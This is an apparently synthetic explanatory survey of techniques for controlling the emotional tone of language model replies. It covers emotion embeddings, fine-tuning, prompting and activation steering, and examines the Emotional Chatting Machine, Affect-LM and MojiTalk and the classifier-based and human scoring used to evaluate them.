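# Controlling the emotional tone of language model output: embeddings, fine-tuning, prompting and steering

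## What it means to choose a language model's emotional tone

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Readers find a tone in a reply as well as facts, and that tone may be cheerful, irritated, sorrowful or flat. Developers want to control it for practical reasons. A customer service bot should stay patient, a novelist may need a furious letter for a villain, and a companion robot should not respond to news of a death in a cold, official tone.

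*Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of choosing a chatbot's emotional tone back to 1975, when Kenneth Colby described a chatbot that simulated emotion with hand-written rules. Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a chatbot for companionship and small talk, in 2014. Work with neural networks grew quickly after *Emotional Chatting Machine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2017) presented a single network that could answer the same message in several different emotions.

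### How a model writes

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the text and computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. It repeats these steps to produce a whole reply. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

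A language model computes next-token probabilities from text using a neural network, a stack of layers that do arithmetic. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer transforms the lists it receives from the layer below. The layers do this using other numbers, called weights, of which large models have billions. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The numbers in the lists are called activations. The network computes them anew for every text, and it computes the probabilities from the activations at the top of the stack.

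Emotion isn't an explicit part of that procedure, but it enters through training on human writing. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a program that predicts human text well needs to represent the difference internally in some way. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives this explanation in its summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), and adds that it does not settle whether models feel anything. In the full paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that stood for particular emotions. At this level, emotional tone consists of many small shifts in which token the model chooses next. The direction for "sad", for example, raised the scores of next tokens such as "grief", "tears"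 and "lonely", and lowered the scores of "excited" and the exclamation mark.

Suppose a user writes "Worst day ever. I arrived late because of the traffic." An ordinary model that Zhou and colleagues trained for comparison answered "You were late", while the Emotional Chatting Machine produced "It's depressing" with the target set to Sad, "Keep smiling! Things will get better" for Happy and "The traffic is too bad!" for Angry. Zhou and colleagues write the task as a probability. For a message X, a target emotion e and a reply Y that consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ:

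P(Y | X, e) = P(y₁ | X, e) × P(y₂ | y₁, X, e) × … × P(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, X, e)

Each factor is one next-token prediction, and e has a bearing on all of them. Without e, the formula describes an ordinary chatbot.

### Recognising, choosing and expressing

The formula takes e as given, so somebody has to supply it. To answer the late commuter well, a system has to recognise that the commuter is upset, choose a fitting emotion for the reply, and express that emotion in words. Wen and colleagues list all three abilities, but much of the literature doesn't separate them. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, a survey by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes one distinction, between recognition, which infers feelings from evidence, and generation, which produces content that expresses or evokes an intended feeling. *Personality-affected Emotion Generation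 in Dialog Systems* (2024) adds a separate category for empathetic responses, where one model does all three jobs by identifying the user's emotion and responding to suit it.

Choosing which emotion a reply should express has no agreed right answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that a sad story may draw sympathy from a friend, anger from an irritable stranger and delight from an enemy. They therefore let the experimenter set the target emotion and left the problem of choosing it to future work. Wen and colleagues built a system that attempts the choice. It starts from the emotion it last expressed, computes a shift from the conversation so far, and weights that shift by a personality profile. They trained and tested it on scripts of the sitcom *Friends*.

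A model can recognize emotion well without expressing it in its replies, so a high recognition score is poor evidence about expression. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained small classifiers to read the emotion of a message from the activations of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. The classifier on the last layer chose the right one of seven labels 79% of the time. When the model replied to the same kind of message with no instructions about tone, only 18% of its replies to angry messages were angry. Few people want an angry chatbot, so this restraint is not a defect, and it probably reflects a choice that developers trained into the model.

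Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar gap inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. Emotion readings at the end of a user's message barely correlated with those just before the reply began (r = 0.11). A low correlation was likely because they had picked messages where the user's feeling ought to differ from the assistant's, but the result still shows that the model does not simply carry the user's emotion over into its answer.

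Controlling emotional tone means making text convey an emotion that someone has already chosen. A fair objection is that this leaves out how to choose the emotion. Wen and colleagues consider it impractical to specify the emotion of every reply in a working product, and a chatbot can express an emotion well and still respond badly if the emotion doesn't suit the conversation.

### Four places to intervene

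A developer can give the network an emotion embedding as an extra input alongside the tokens. The embedding is a list of numbers, learned during training, that represents an emotion category such as Angry or Happy. Zhou and colleagues feed in such an embedding at every generation step, so every next-token probability depends on it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on chosen examples, such as conversations in which one person consoles another, until similar replies become more likely. If the examples pair instructions with answers, this is called instruction tuning.

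Prompting changes the text that the model continues and leaves its weights unchanged. A request about tone usually goes in the system prompt, which comes before the user's first message and applies throughout the conversation. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), for example, the system prompt is "Always reply in anger" followed by a length limit. The request changes the model's activations, and through them its output probabilities, but the effect ends with the conversation, as Jurafsky and Martin note of prompts in general.

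Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the emotion vector v, to a model's activations h at one or more layers while the model writes. The activations become h + αv, where α is the steering strength. *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) obtains v by subtracting a model's activations in neutral replies from those in emotional ones.

### Two ways of describing an emotion

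Whichever method developers use, they need a way to specify the tone they want. The simplest is a list of categories. Most researchers use the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. Mikels's list, as Wu and colleagues describe it, has eight emotions and divides the pleasant ones into amusement, awe, contentment and excitement.

The alternative is to give an emotion coordinates. In James Russell's circumplex model, valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from deactivated to activated, so that excitement and relaxation share a positive valence and differ in arousal. Some researchers add dominance, the sense of being in control or at the mercy of events. Wen and colleagues place the six basic emotions on these scales with figures from a 1977 study by Russell and Albert Mehrabian. From the highest arousal to the lowest, they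 are:

| Emotion | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.82 | −0.62 | −0.43 |
| Surprise | 0.67 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Anger | 0.59 | −0.51 | 0.25 |
| Joy | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Disgust | 0.35 | −0.60 | 0.11 |
| Sadness | −0.27 | −0.63 | −0.33 |

Anger and sadness are about equally unpleasant and differ mainly in arousal. Anger and fear differ mainly in dominance. (The figures for fear are for the word "terrified" in the original study, which helps explain the very high arousal.) Anger and disgust are close on all three scales, and Zhang and Zhong found that the two overlapped heavily in the activations of all four models they mapped.

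Emotion categories are easy to request and score, but a bare label can't express degree, and a fixed list leaves some emotions out. Zhang and Zhong note that Ekman's six emotions don't include pride or envy. Coordinates such as valence and arousal can express degree, but they make anger hard to distinguish from disgust. Models appear to support both descriptions. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted a separate direction for each of 171 emotion words, and the two main axes along which those directions varied correlated with human ratings of valence (r = 0.81) and arousal (r = 0.66). The researchers did not find this surprising and expected much simpler language tools to show a similar pattern.

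### How researchers score the result

The easiest way to test whether a reply expresses the requested emotion is to use a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign an emotion to a text. Emotion accuracy is the share of replies to which the classifier assigns the requested emotion, but papers calculate it differently. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) counts a success when the classifier's score for the requested emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, passes 0.5, while Dong and colleagues average the probabilities that their classifier gives to the requested emotion. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. A classifier's accuracy also depends on its training examples, and one that learned to recognise anger from insults on social media may well miss an icily polite complaint.

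Researchers can use a language model as the judge instead. Dong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate every reply from 0 to 100 on each basic emotion, which captures strength as well as presence. This method can become circular if the same model, or a related one, also helps produce the data. In Zhang and Zhong's study, Qwen3-32B labelled the users' messages, wrote or rewrote many of them, and then judged the emotion of the replies, some of which came from a smaller Qwen model. They list this among their limitations. If Qwen models classify disgust in the same unusual way, the scores from such a design would not reveal it.

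Human raters avoid that problem but are slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues had three annotators score each reply for emotion (0 or 1) and content (0, 1 or 2). The annotators agreed well about emotion, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and less well about content, at 0.44. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people and describes its study as the first human evaluation of emotional tone under activation steering. Earlier studies had relied on classifiers.

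None of these scores is enough alone. A reply that consisted of the word "furious" forty times would satisfy most emotion classifiers and help nobody, so careful studies check fluency and content separately. For fluency the usual measure is perplexity, which tells how predictable a text is to some language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens. If the scoring model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean more predictable text. Dong and colleagues use a separate model, Llama 3.1, to compute perplexity over the question and the reply together. Text that repeats one phrase endlessly can still score very well, because it is extremely predictable.

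To check content, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark whether each reply touched on the user's question at all, a lenient test that a vague answer can pass. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) uses a stricter test that measures how much of the original meaning survives steering. It reports that figure next to the emotion score, so readers can see when text with stronger emotion loses meaning. The study with 190 raters also tracked whether the text remained comprehensible.

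### Two charges against the earlier methods

Dong and colleagues justify their method by criticizing earlier ones. They write that instruction-tuned models perform reasonably well but are inflexible, and that some methods depend on a fixed set of emotions that cannot adjust to a changing situation. They also describe earlier methods as "tied to specific models or training sets".

The first complaint is about rigidity, a control method's inability to go beyond its fixed emotions, intensities or settings, or to fit the situation. The other is partly about dataset dependence, which is how much a method's results come from, and are limited to, the data it was built on. Dependence on one model is a separate problem. An emotion embedding has no meaning outside the network that learned it, and an emotion vector must be extracted again for each model because every model has its own activations. Only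 a prompt can be moved between models unchanged, though the models may respond to it differently.

Dong and colleagues offer little direct evidence for either criticism. To support the claim that instruction tuning is inflexible, they cite a paper on its general limits. For the criticism about fixed categories, they cite EmoLLMs, a family of models that recognise emotion in text rather than generate emotional text. Their main experiments compare steered models with the same models unsteered, not with fine-tuned or embedding-based methods. Their own method also starts from a list of only five emotions, and from 500 questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote.

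Both criticisms may still be true, and both can be tested. To test for rigidity, a researcher can request an emotion that was not on the original list, request a mild version of one that was, or send the system a message that the chosen emotion does not suit. To test for dataset dependence, a researcher can apply the method to text from another source or in another language and compare the scores.

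## The Emotional Chatting Machine: a learned vector for each emotion

Minlie Huang's group at Tsinghua University released the Emotional Chatting Machine in 2017 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2018. Earlier chatbots that expressed emotion followed hand-written rules or learned from small collections of text. Huang's group trained theirs on more than four million replies from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The system takes a message and one of six labels (Angry, Disgust, Happy, Like, Sad or Other) and writes a reply in Chinese to match the label.

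The work drew news coverage around the world. China Daily (2017) reported that when Huang tested the machine with a critical remark about Valentine's Day, it replied "Happy Valentines Day!" in happy mode and "you're just showing off!" in angry mode. Huang called the project an initial exploration, since the machine had no voice or facial expressions. Tsinghua University's later feature on the group, *How can artificial intelligence manage emotional conversations?*, reports a claim that the system can identify emotions as well as engage with them, but the published system has no component that works out how the user feels.

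### The encoder and the decoder

The system is a sequence-to-sequence model, a design that researchers first used for machine translation and then for chatbots. It consists of two networks. The encoder reads the message one word at a time, and the decoder writes the reply one word at a time. Both are built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), small networks that keep a running list of numbers, the state, and update it whenever a new word arrives. For the encoder:

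h_t = GRU(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the t-th word of the message, and h_t is the state after that word, a list of 256 numbers that carries information about the message up to that point.

Before each word of the reply, the decoder computes a weighted average of the encoder's states, the context vector c_t. The weights depend on the decoder's own state, so "traffic" can count heavily at one moment and "late" at another. The decoder then updates its state s_t and turns it into probabilities:

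s_t = GRU(s_{t−1}, [c_t ; e(y_{t−1})])

o_t = softmax(W_o s_t)

The semicolon means that two lists are joined end to end. The term e(y_{t−1}) is a list of 100 numbers that represents the previous word of the reply. The weights W_o score each of the 40,000 words in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model that answered the late commuter with "You were late" had only these parts.

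The finished system uses beam search, keeping the 20 most probable partial replies at every step. It then discards any reply that contains an unknown word and ranks the rest by probability.

### A constant input for each emotion

The emotion embedding adds one item to the decoder's input:

s_t = GRU(s_{t−1}, [c_t ; e(y_{t−1}) ; v_e])

The new item, v_e, is a list of 100 numbers, with a separate list for each of the six categories. The numbers start out random, and nobody assigns them meanings. Each real reply in the training data has an emotion label, and training adjusts the matching list, along with all the other weights, to make the words of that reply more probable. After half a million sad replies, the list for Sad makes the decoder favor words that are common in sad replies.

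Zhou and colleagues thought this mechanism insufficient by itself. The embedding stays the same throughout a reply, and they feared that a constant push towards emotion would damage the grammar. It also tended to produce replies whose emotion was hard to notice. In the training data, too, 73.7% of the emotional replies contained only common words, and their emotion was implicit or ambiguous. The team added an internal memory to address the first problem and an external memory to address the second.

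### An emotion state that runs down

The internal memory rests on a finding from psychology that emotional responses are short-lived and change as they unfold. Each category has a starting emotion state M, a list of 256 numbers learned in training. The decoder draws on this state at every word and also erases part of it. In slightly simplified notation:

r_t = sigmoid(W_r [e(y_{t−1}) ; s_{t−1} ; c_t])

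s_t = GRU(s_{t−1}, [c_t ; e(y_{t−1}) ; r_t ⊗ M_t])

w_t = sigmoid(W_w s_t)

M_{t+1} = w_t ⊗ M_t

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The read gate r_t sets how much of the remaining emotion reaches the decoder for the next word. The write gate w_t sets how much of it remains afterwards and, despite its name, can only erase. The formula for s_t omits the embedding v_e, which the full system also uses.

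Suppose the target is Sad and the reply is "It's depressing." One of the 256 numbers might develop as follows, with invented gate values:

| Word | State before | Read gate | Reaches the decoder | Write gate | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 's | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| depressing | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| . | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

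In this example, most of the emotion goes into the choice of "depressing", and almost none is left by the full stop. Real gates may not follow this pattern. But every write gate is below 1, so the state can only shrink, and a term in the training objective pushes it towards zero by the end of the reply. This works for a short outburst but poorly for anger that builds through a reply and peaks in the last sentence, because the state cannot grow.

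### A separate vocabulary for emotion words

The external memory is a list of emotion words such as "lovely" and "awesome", kept apart from generic words such as "person" and "day". At each step the decoder computes one set of probabilities over the generic words, P_g, and another over the emotion words, P_e. Each set adds up to 1. A single number, the type selector a_t, then divides the total between them:

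a_t = sigmoid(v_u · s_t)

P(y_t = a generic word) = (1 − a_t) × P_g

P(y_t = an emotion word) = a_t × P_e

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that after "It's" in the same reply, "depressing" has a probability of 0.40 among the emotion words and "late" has a probability of 0.25 among the generic ones. If the type selector is 0.8, "depressing" ends up with 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 and "late" with 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the selector is 0.1, "late" is more likely, with 0.225 against 0.04 for "depressing". The choice to use an emotion word is therefore separate from the choice of which one to use. A researcher can read the selector's value directly, while the embedding and the internal memory are harder to inspect.

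Training minimizes a sum of three terms for each pair of message and reply:

L = −Σ p_t log o_t − Σ q_t log a_t + ‖M_end‖

The first term is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the word in the real reply. In the second term, q_t is 1 if the real word is an emotion word and 0 otherwise, so the term rewards a high type selector only for emotion words. The first term already penalizes a high selector when the real word is generic, because a high selector makes every generic word less probable. The last term is the size of the emotion left in the internal memory at the end of the reply.

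Zhou and colleagues first trained a plain model on about 9.7 million pairs of Weibo posts and replies, then used its weights as the starting point for the emotional versions. Each version then took about a week to train on one graphics card.

### Where the labels came from

Each training example needs a message, a reply and the reply's emotion. No large dataset of this kind existed, so the researchers made one in two steps.

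They started with 23,105 Weibo sentences labelled by hand for a Chinese emotion classification competition. Of the competition's eight categories, Fear made up only 1.5% of the sentences (roughly 350) and Surprise 4.4% (roughly 1,000), and they dropped both. They trained several classifiers on the rest. A method that looked up words in an emotion dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.432 on held-out sentences. The best neural network, a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions), reached 0.623.

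They then ran that network over a public collection of Weibo conversations with 219,905 posts and about 4.3 million replies, and kept whatever label it gave. The training set came out very uneven:

| Label | Training replies |
|---|---|
| Other | 1,365,371 |
| Like | 1,226,954 |
| Disgust | 689,295 |
| Sad | 537,028 |
| Happy | 306,364 |
| Angry | 234,635 |

If the classifier was as accurate on replies as on the competition sentences (0.623), about three in eight labels are wrong. Zhou and colleagues considered the labels good enough to train on in practice and left the effect of the errors to future work.

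### What the tests found

For the automatic test, the researchers set aside 1,000 posts, had each model reply to them, and ran the emotion classifier over the replies. They added the mechanisms one at a time:

| Model | Perplexity | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model, no emotion input | 68.0 | 0.179 |
| Embedding only | 62.5 | 0.724 |
| Embedding and internal memory | 61.8 | 0.731 |
| Full system | 65.9 | 0.773 |

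The plain model's score of 0.179 is about what chance would give. Its replies don't depend on the requested emotion, so the same reply is compared with all six labels and matches exactly one, for a score of 0.167.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the embedding, the simplest of the three mechanisms. The internal memory adds less than one percentage point of accuracy and lowers perplexity slightly. The external memory adds four points but raises perplexity, probably because, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, training now has to get the type selector right as well as the words. Every emotional version still predicts text better than the plain model, as expected, since the emotion label gives information about the words to come.

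Human annotators gave lower scores. In the published test, they marked each reply 0 or 1 for emotion, and the marks averaged 0.424 for the full system, 0.363 for the embedding alone and 0.152 for the plain model. More than half of the full system's replies therefore failed to convey the requested emotion to a reader. The annotators agreed well about emotion, so careless marking is unlikely to explain the low scores.

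Zhou and colleagues also asked people which of two replies they preferred, and the results depended strongly on the design of the test. In the 2017 version, five judges saw a post, an emotion category and the models' replies. They preferred the full system to the plain model 99.2% of the time, and to the embedding alone 67.4% of the time. The plain model was unlikely to be preferred because it could not use the category. The same judges rated its replies almost exactly as natural as the full system's, at 2.678 against 2.700 on a scale with a maximum of 3. In the version published the next year, people preferred the full system to the plain model about 61% of the time.

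### One classifier as labeller and scorer

The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the output. Suppose it wrongly labels replies like "What do you mean?" as Angry. The system then learns to write "What do you mean?" when the target is Angry, and the classifier counts the result as a success, so the mistake doesn't lower the score. Emotion accuracy here measures how well the system learned to match the classifier's labels, which is why the system can score 0.773 even though the classifier is right only 62.3% of the time.

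A rough calculation suggests that the classifier's errors alone could produce most of the gap between 0.773 and 0.424. Out of 100 replies, the classifier marks 77 as matching the requested emotion. If 62% of those verdicts are right, 48 of the replies really match, compared with the 42 that human raters found. The calculation leaves out matching replies that the classifier rejected and assumes that its errors fall evenly on all emotions.

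Another team later repeated the comparison. Shen and Feng (2020), in *CDL*, rebuilt the Emotional Chatting Machine as a baseline for their own system, trained it on a related set of 1.1 million Weibo pairs, and scored it with a classifier of their own (accuracy 65.6%) and with three human raters. The two studies give these emotion scores:

| Study and system | Classifier | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
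| Zhou and colleagues: plain model | 0.179 | 0.152 |
| Zhou and colleagues: embedding only | 0.724 | 0.363 |
| Zhou and colleagues: full system | 0.773 | 0.424 |
| Shen and Feng: plain model | 0.244 | 0.204 |
| Shen and Feng: embedding only | 0.693 | 0.354 |
| Shen and Feng: Emotional Chatting Machine | 0.753 | 0.483 |
| Shen and Feng: their own system | 0.823 | 0.582 |

In both studies, the systems rank in the same order by classifier score and by human rating, which supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that the full system beats the embedding alone. The absolute scores are not reliable, though, because the classifier's are 0.24 to 0.36 higher than the raters' for every system with an emotion input. The difference is small for the plain models.

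Shen and Feng relied on the classifier even more, using it in training as well as evaluation. After ordinary training, they improved their system by reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to increase a numerical reward. Their reward for emotion was the classifier's probability for the requested emotion plus half the share of matching emotion words in the reply. The same classifier later scored the system, so the system could score well by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Shen and Feng knew that reward training can go wrong in this way. To keep the text readable, they also trained the system on real conversations after every update, and they rewarded replies from which a second model could reconstruct the original message.

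The system's emotion score was 0.099 higher than the Emotional Chatting Machine's according to human raters and 0.070 higher according to the classifier. This gives some reassurance that the system did not mainly learn to fool the classifier, because the classifier's score should then have risen more than the raters'.

Huang's group used human scorers when it turned the task into a public competition. In *Overview of the NTCIR-14 Short Text Generation Subtask* (2019), Zhang and Huang describe labelling more than a million Weibo pairs with a classifier of about 62% accuracy, as before, but keeping only the replies on which the classifier was confident. Eleven teams entered systems that had to answer 200 posts in each of five emotions. Three trained annotators gave every reply a 2 if it was coherent, fluent and in the right emotion, a 1 if it was coherent and fluent but in the wrong emotion,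 and a 0 otherwise. The best entry, which combined a neural model with hand-written rules, averaged 0.953. The neural model alone averaged 0.738.

Human scoring keeps the test from being circular, but the classifier's mistakes remain in the training data. Some later work also checks the automatic labels. In *EmoStance* (2026), a language model labels utterances with emoji, and people chose emoji for 120 of the same utterances in an audit separate from the rating of replies. The people's choices and the model's overlapped by only 0.449, where 1 would mean identical distributions. Grouping the emoji into broader emotional regions raised the overlap to 0.670, so part of the disagreement was about which of several similar emoji to use. *EmoStance* presents this as evidence about its sample, not as proof that the model's labels can replace people's.

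### Anger, disgust and unlikely replies

Angry replies made up the smallest share of the training data, about 5%, and Zhou and colleagues' raters gave them the lowest content scores of any emotion. Shen and Feng similarly found that the plain model, which ignores emotion, wrote the best replies to angry requests on content alone.

Zhang and Huang also found anger and disgust to be the weakest emotions in their competition, and suggested that the data contained too few examples of both. That may be right for anger, but it is a poor explanation for disgust, which had more than twice as many training replies as happiness in the original dataset. Shen and Feng's data contain almost the same number of replies labelled Like (197,565) and Disgust (197,428), yet their raters gave the Emotional Chatting Machine 0.690 for Like and 0.325 for Disgust.

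The number of words the emotion dictionary lists for each emotion also matters. The list that Shen and Feng used had 1,629 words for Like, 1,142 for Disgust and only 30 for Angry, so a mechanism that works by picking an emotion word has few to choose from when the emotion is anger. A reply can be angry without using such words. Shen and Feng's own system answered a remark about creativity with "You do not understand life at all!", which is plainly angry but contains no word for anger. Asked for an angry reply to the same remark, the Emotional Chatting Machine produced "how come you are still up?"

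One competition entry fed the emotion category into the network as an embedding, much as Zhou and colleagues did. It was among the better entries overall, with an average of 0.821, but it did poorly on anger. Annotators gave full marks to 93 of its 200 happy replies and to only 5 of the 200 replies meant to be angry. Another 110 of those 200 were coherent and fluent but not angry. The embedding had evidently learned something about happiness but very little about anger, and the model often produced ordinary conversation instead.

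The post also affects which emotions the system can express. Zhou and colleagues counted how often each emotion in a post led to each emotion in a reply. Happy posts usually drew replies labelled Like, and posts often drew replies in the same emotion, which the researchers read as empathy. Few people on Weibo answer a happy post with anger or disgust, and the system did badly when asked for such replies. In one test post, somebody had laughed until they cried on learning the truth about something. The system's "disgusted" reply was "Is this true?" and its "angry" reply was "What do you mean? I don't understand."

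Zhou and colleagues offer two possible causes, a lack of training data for rare pairings and errors by the classifier. Both make the system dependent on its dataset. It estimates the probability of a reply given a message and an emotion together, so the combination has to occur often enough in training, with the right label. The system may express an emotion well in answer to one post and fail completely in answer to another. In its defence, people also find it hard to write an angry answer to somebody else's happiness, as Zhang and Huang point out about their own test, which required a reply in all five emotions to every post.

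Chatbots of this kind tended to give safe answers such as "I don't know" to almost anything. Shen and Feng argue that an emotion embedding makes this worse, because it narrows the set of suitable replies until the model settles on the most frequent one for the emotion. In their examples, a birthday greeting and a remark that pets live better than humans both get the reply "Haha, you too" when the target emotion is Happy. The stock reply for Disgust is "You are so bad".

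Their measurements support this argument less well than their examples do. They measured variety as the number of distinct word pairs divided by the total number of words, and the Emotional Chatting Machine scored 0.177 against 0.119 for the plain model. Some of that difference is to be expected, since replies in six emotions use a wider range of words than replies in none. The system could still be repetitive within each emotion without the overall measure showing it. Its quality results were less favourable, with fewer than 30% of its replies getting full marks from Shen and Feng's raters for both content and emotion.

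### Six categories and no dial

An operator can choose among six settings, including Other. There is no Fear setting because the competition data held too few frightened sentences. To add one, someone would need to label enough frightened sentences to train a classifier, relabel the Weibo replies and retrain the system, which takes about a week per model.

The system also has no setting for intensity. The training labels don't distinguish mild irritation from rage, so the embedding for Angry represents something like the average angry reply on Weibo. An operator could multiply the embedding by one half before feeding it in, but the network never met such an input in training, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test one. (Affect-LM, a language model from the same year that Ghosh and colleagues built, also uses emotion categories, but it carries on the emotion of a text instead of answering a message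 in a chosen one.)

Someone has to choose the emotion label, though Zhou and colleagues suggest two ways to automate the choice. One is to give the chatbot a personality and background knowledge. The other is to look up which emotion most often follows the message's emotion in the training data. The lookup would be easy to build, but it would copy the habits of Weibo users and rely on labels from the same classifier.

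*Emotion-aware Chat Machine* (2021) describes a successor that chooses the emotion of its reply instead of being given a label. Its evaluation also uses human raters, but they mark the emotion of a reply as wrong only if it plainly clashes with the message, such as a happy answer to an angry post. Zhou and colleagues' raters had to find one particular emotion in the reply, so a bland, polite answer would pass the looser test but fail theirs.

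## Other emotion embeddings, from word categories to emoji

The Emotional Chatting Machine had six emotion settings and no control over intensity, and its labels came from a classifier that was often wrong. Other researchers also gave their networks a learned emotion input, but they used different signals and other sources of labels.

### A dial on each word's score

Ghosh, Chollet and colleagues (2017), in *Affect-LM*, built a language model with an adjustable strength of emotion. A user might give it the opening "I feel so" and ask it to go on in a sad tone. The model gives every word in its 10,000-word vocabulary a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

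score(i) = U_i · f(c) + β (V_i · g(e)) + b_i

P(next word = i) = exp(score(i)) / Σ_j exp(score(j))

The first term measures how well word i fits the words so far (c), as processed by a recurrent network f, and b_i reflects how common the word is. The middle term adds the emotion, given as a list e of five yes-or-no values for positive emotion, anger, sadness, anxiety and negative emotion in general. A small network g turns e into 200 numbers. Each word also has 200 numbers, V_i, which training adjusts so that words that go with an emotion get a bonus when that emotion is switched on. The affect strength β multiplies this bonus, so setting β to 0 leaves an ordinary language model.

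The Emotional Chatting Machine feeds its embedding into the decoder's state, where it mixes with information about the sentence so far. Affect-LM adds emotion only at the end, to the word scores, so for a fixed emotion a word gets the same bonus at every position, whether or not it fits. Suppose, with invented figures, that "the" is 20 times as likely as "scared" at a point that calls for an article, and that the anxiety bonus is 1 for "scared" and 0 for "the". At β = 3 the odds of "scared" over "the" rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and the two words become equally likely. At β = 5 the factor is about 148, and "scared" becomes about seven times as likely as "the".

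Samples from the model in *Adapting a Language Model for Controlled Affective Text Generation* (2020) show this kind of breakdown. Given the opening "There exists" and the category Anxious, Affect-LM wrote loose but recognizable phone conversation at strength 3, but at strength 5 it ended by repeating "fear factor" four times.

The training data probably influenced the phrase, since *Fear Factor* was an American television show. Ghosh and colleagues trained the model on the Fisher corpus, transcripts of 11,700 telephone calls in which strangers discussed a set topic. The emotion labels came from a program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which looked up the words in a dictionary that assigns them to psychological categories. "Worry", for example, belongs to anxiety. LIWC marked "i will fight in the war" as anger and negative emotion, but not as any of the other three categories.

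A dictionary doesn't account for context. LIWC counts "This is not good" as positive because "good" is on its positive list, as *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025) notes. According to *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026), LIWC also can't model the scope of a negation or turn-taking in conversation. These mistakes enter Affect-LM's training, where a speaker's "not good" counts as positive emotion.

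Ghosh and colleagues generated more than 200 sentences at different settings of β and had two people rate each one on seven-point scales for emotion and grammar. Happy sentences seemed happier as β rose. Sad and anxious sentences conveyed their emotions much better at β = 3 than at weaker settings. Grammar worsened as β rose for every category except anger, though the drop was statistically significant only at the one or two highest settings. Controlling the category of emotion worked less well than controlling its strength. Raters could not separate anger from sadness and anxiety in the sentences meant to be angry, and Ghosh and colleagues concluded that those sentences probably expressed a general negative feeling.

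The emotion input also slightly improved ordinary word prediction. Perplexity fell from 37.97 to 37.89 on held-out Fisher calls, and from 104.74 to 101.19 on a set of product-opinion videos, which contain more emotional words. A small gain is expected, because LIWC computes its five values from words that the recurrent network has already read.

### Emoji as labels

*MojiTalk* (Zhou and Wang, 2017) uses the emoji in Twitter replies as emotion labels. (This is Xianda Zhou, not the Zhou who led the work on the Emotional Chatting Machine.) Zhou and Wang collected conversations from three days in August 2017 in which the reply contained at least one of 64 common emoji. If a reply had several, they used the one that appeared most often in it, and in a tie, the one that was rarer across the dataset. This gave them 596,959 training pairs without any annotators. They also shortened "yessss" to "yess"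 rather than "yes" to keep some of the intensity.

Their basic model is an encoder and decoder much like the Emotional Chatting Machine's. It turns the emoji into an embedding of 12 numbers, joins this to the encoded tweet, and gives both to the decoder. The replies were monotonous, and nearly all the published samples begin with "i'm". Zhou and Wang therefore extended the model into a conditional variational autoencoder, which adds a random list of numbers to the decoder's input. During training, the network learns to use that list to represent how replies to the same tweet differ, so a new random draw gives a different reply. The share of three-word sequences that were distinct rose from 0.036 to 0.365, compared with 0.757 in the human replies.

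A further version used reinforcement learning, with an emoji classifier's probability for the requested emoji as the reward. Zhou and Wang switched the reward off when the classifier already ranked that emoji first and halved it for ranks two to five, so that the model would not collapse into a few stock phrases. They then used the same classifier to score the results:

| Replies | Requested emoji ranked first | Requested emoji in top five |
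|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 33.9% | 58.1% |
| Autoencoder | 41.4% | 75.1% |
| Autoencoder with reward | 42.1% | 77.3% |
| Replies written by people | 32.1% | 57.8% |

The classifier recognized the emoji more easily in the machine's replies than in the real replies where people had used them. This is a reason to be cautious about the score, and it doesn't show that the machine expresses emotion better than people do. For both autoencoder versions, Zhou and Wang generated five replies and kept the one the classifier scored highest, but they did not do this for the basic model.

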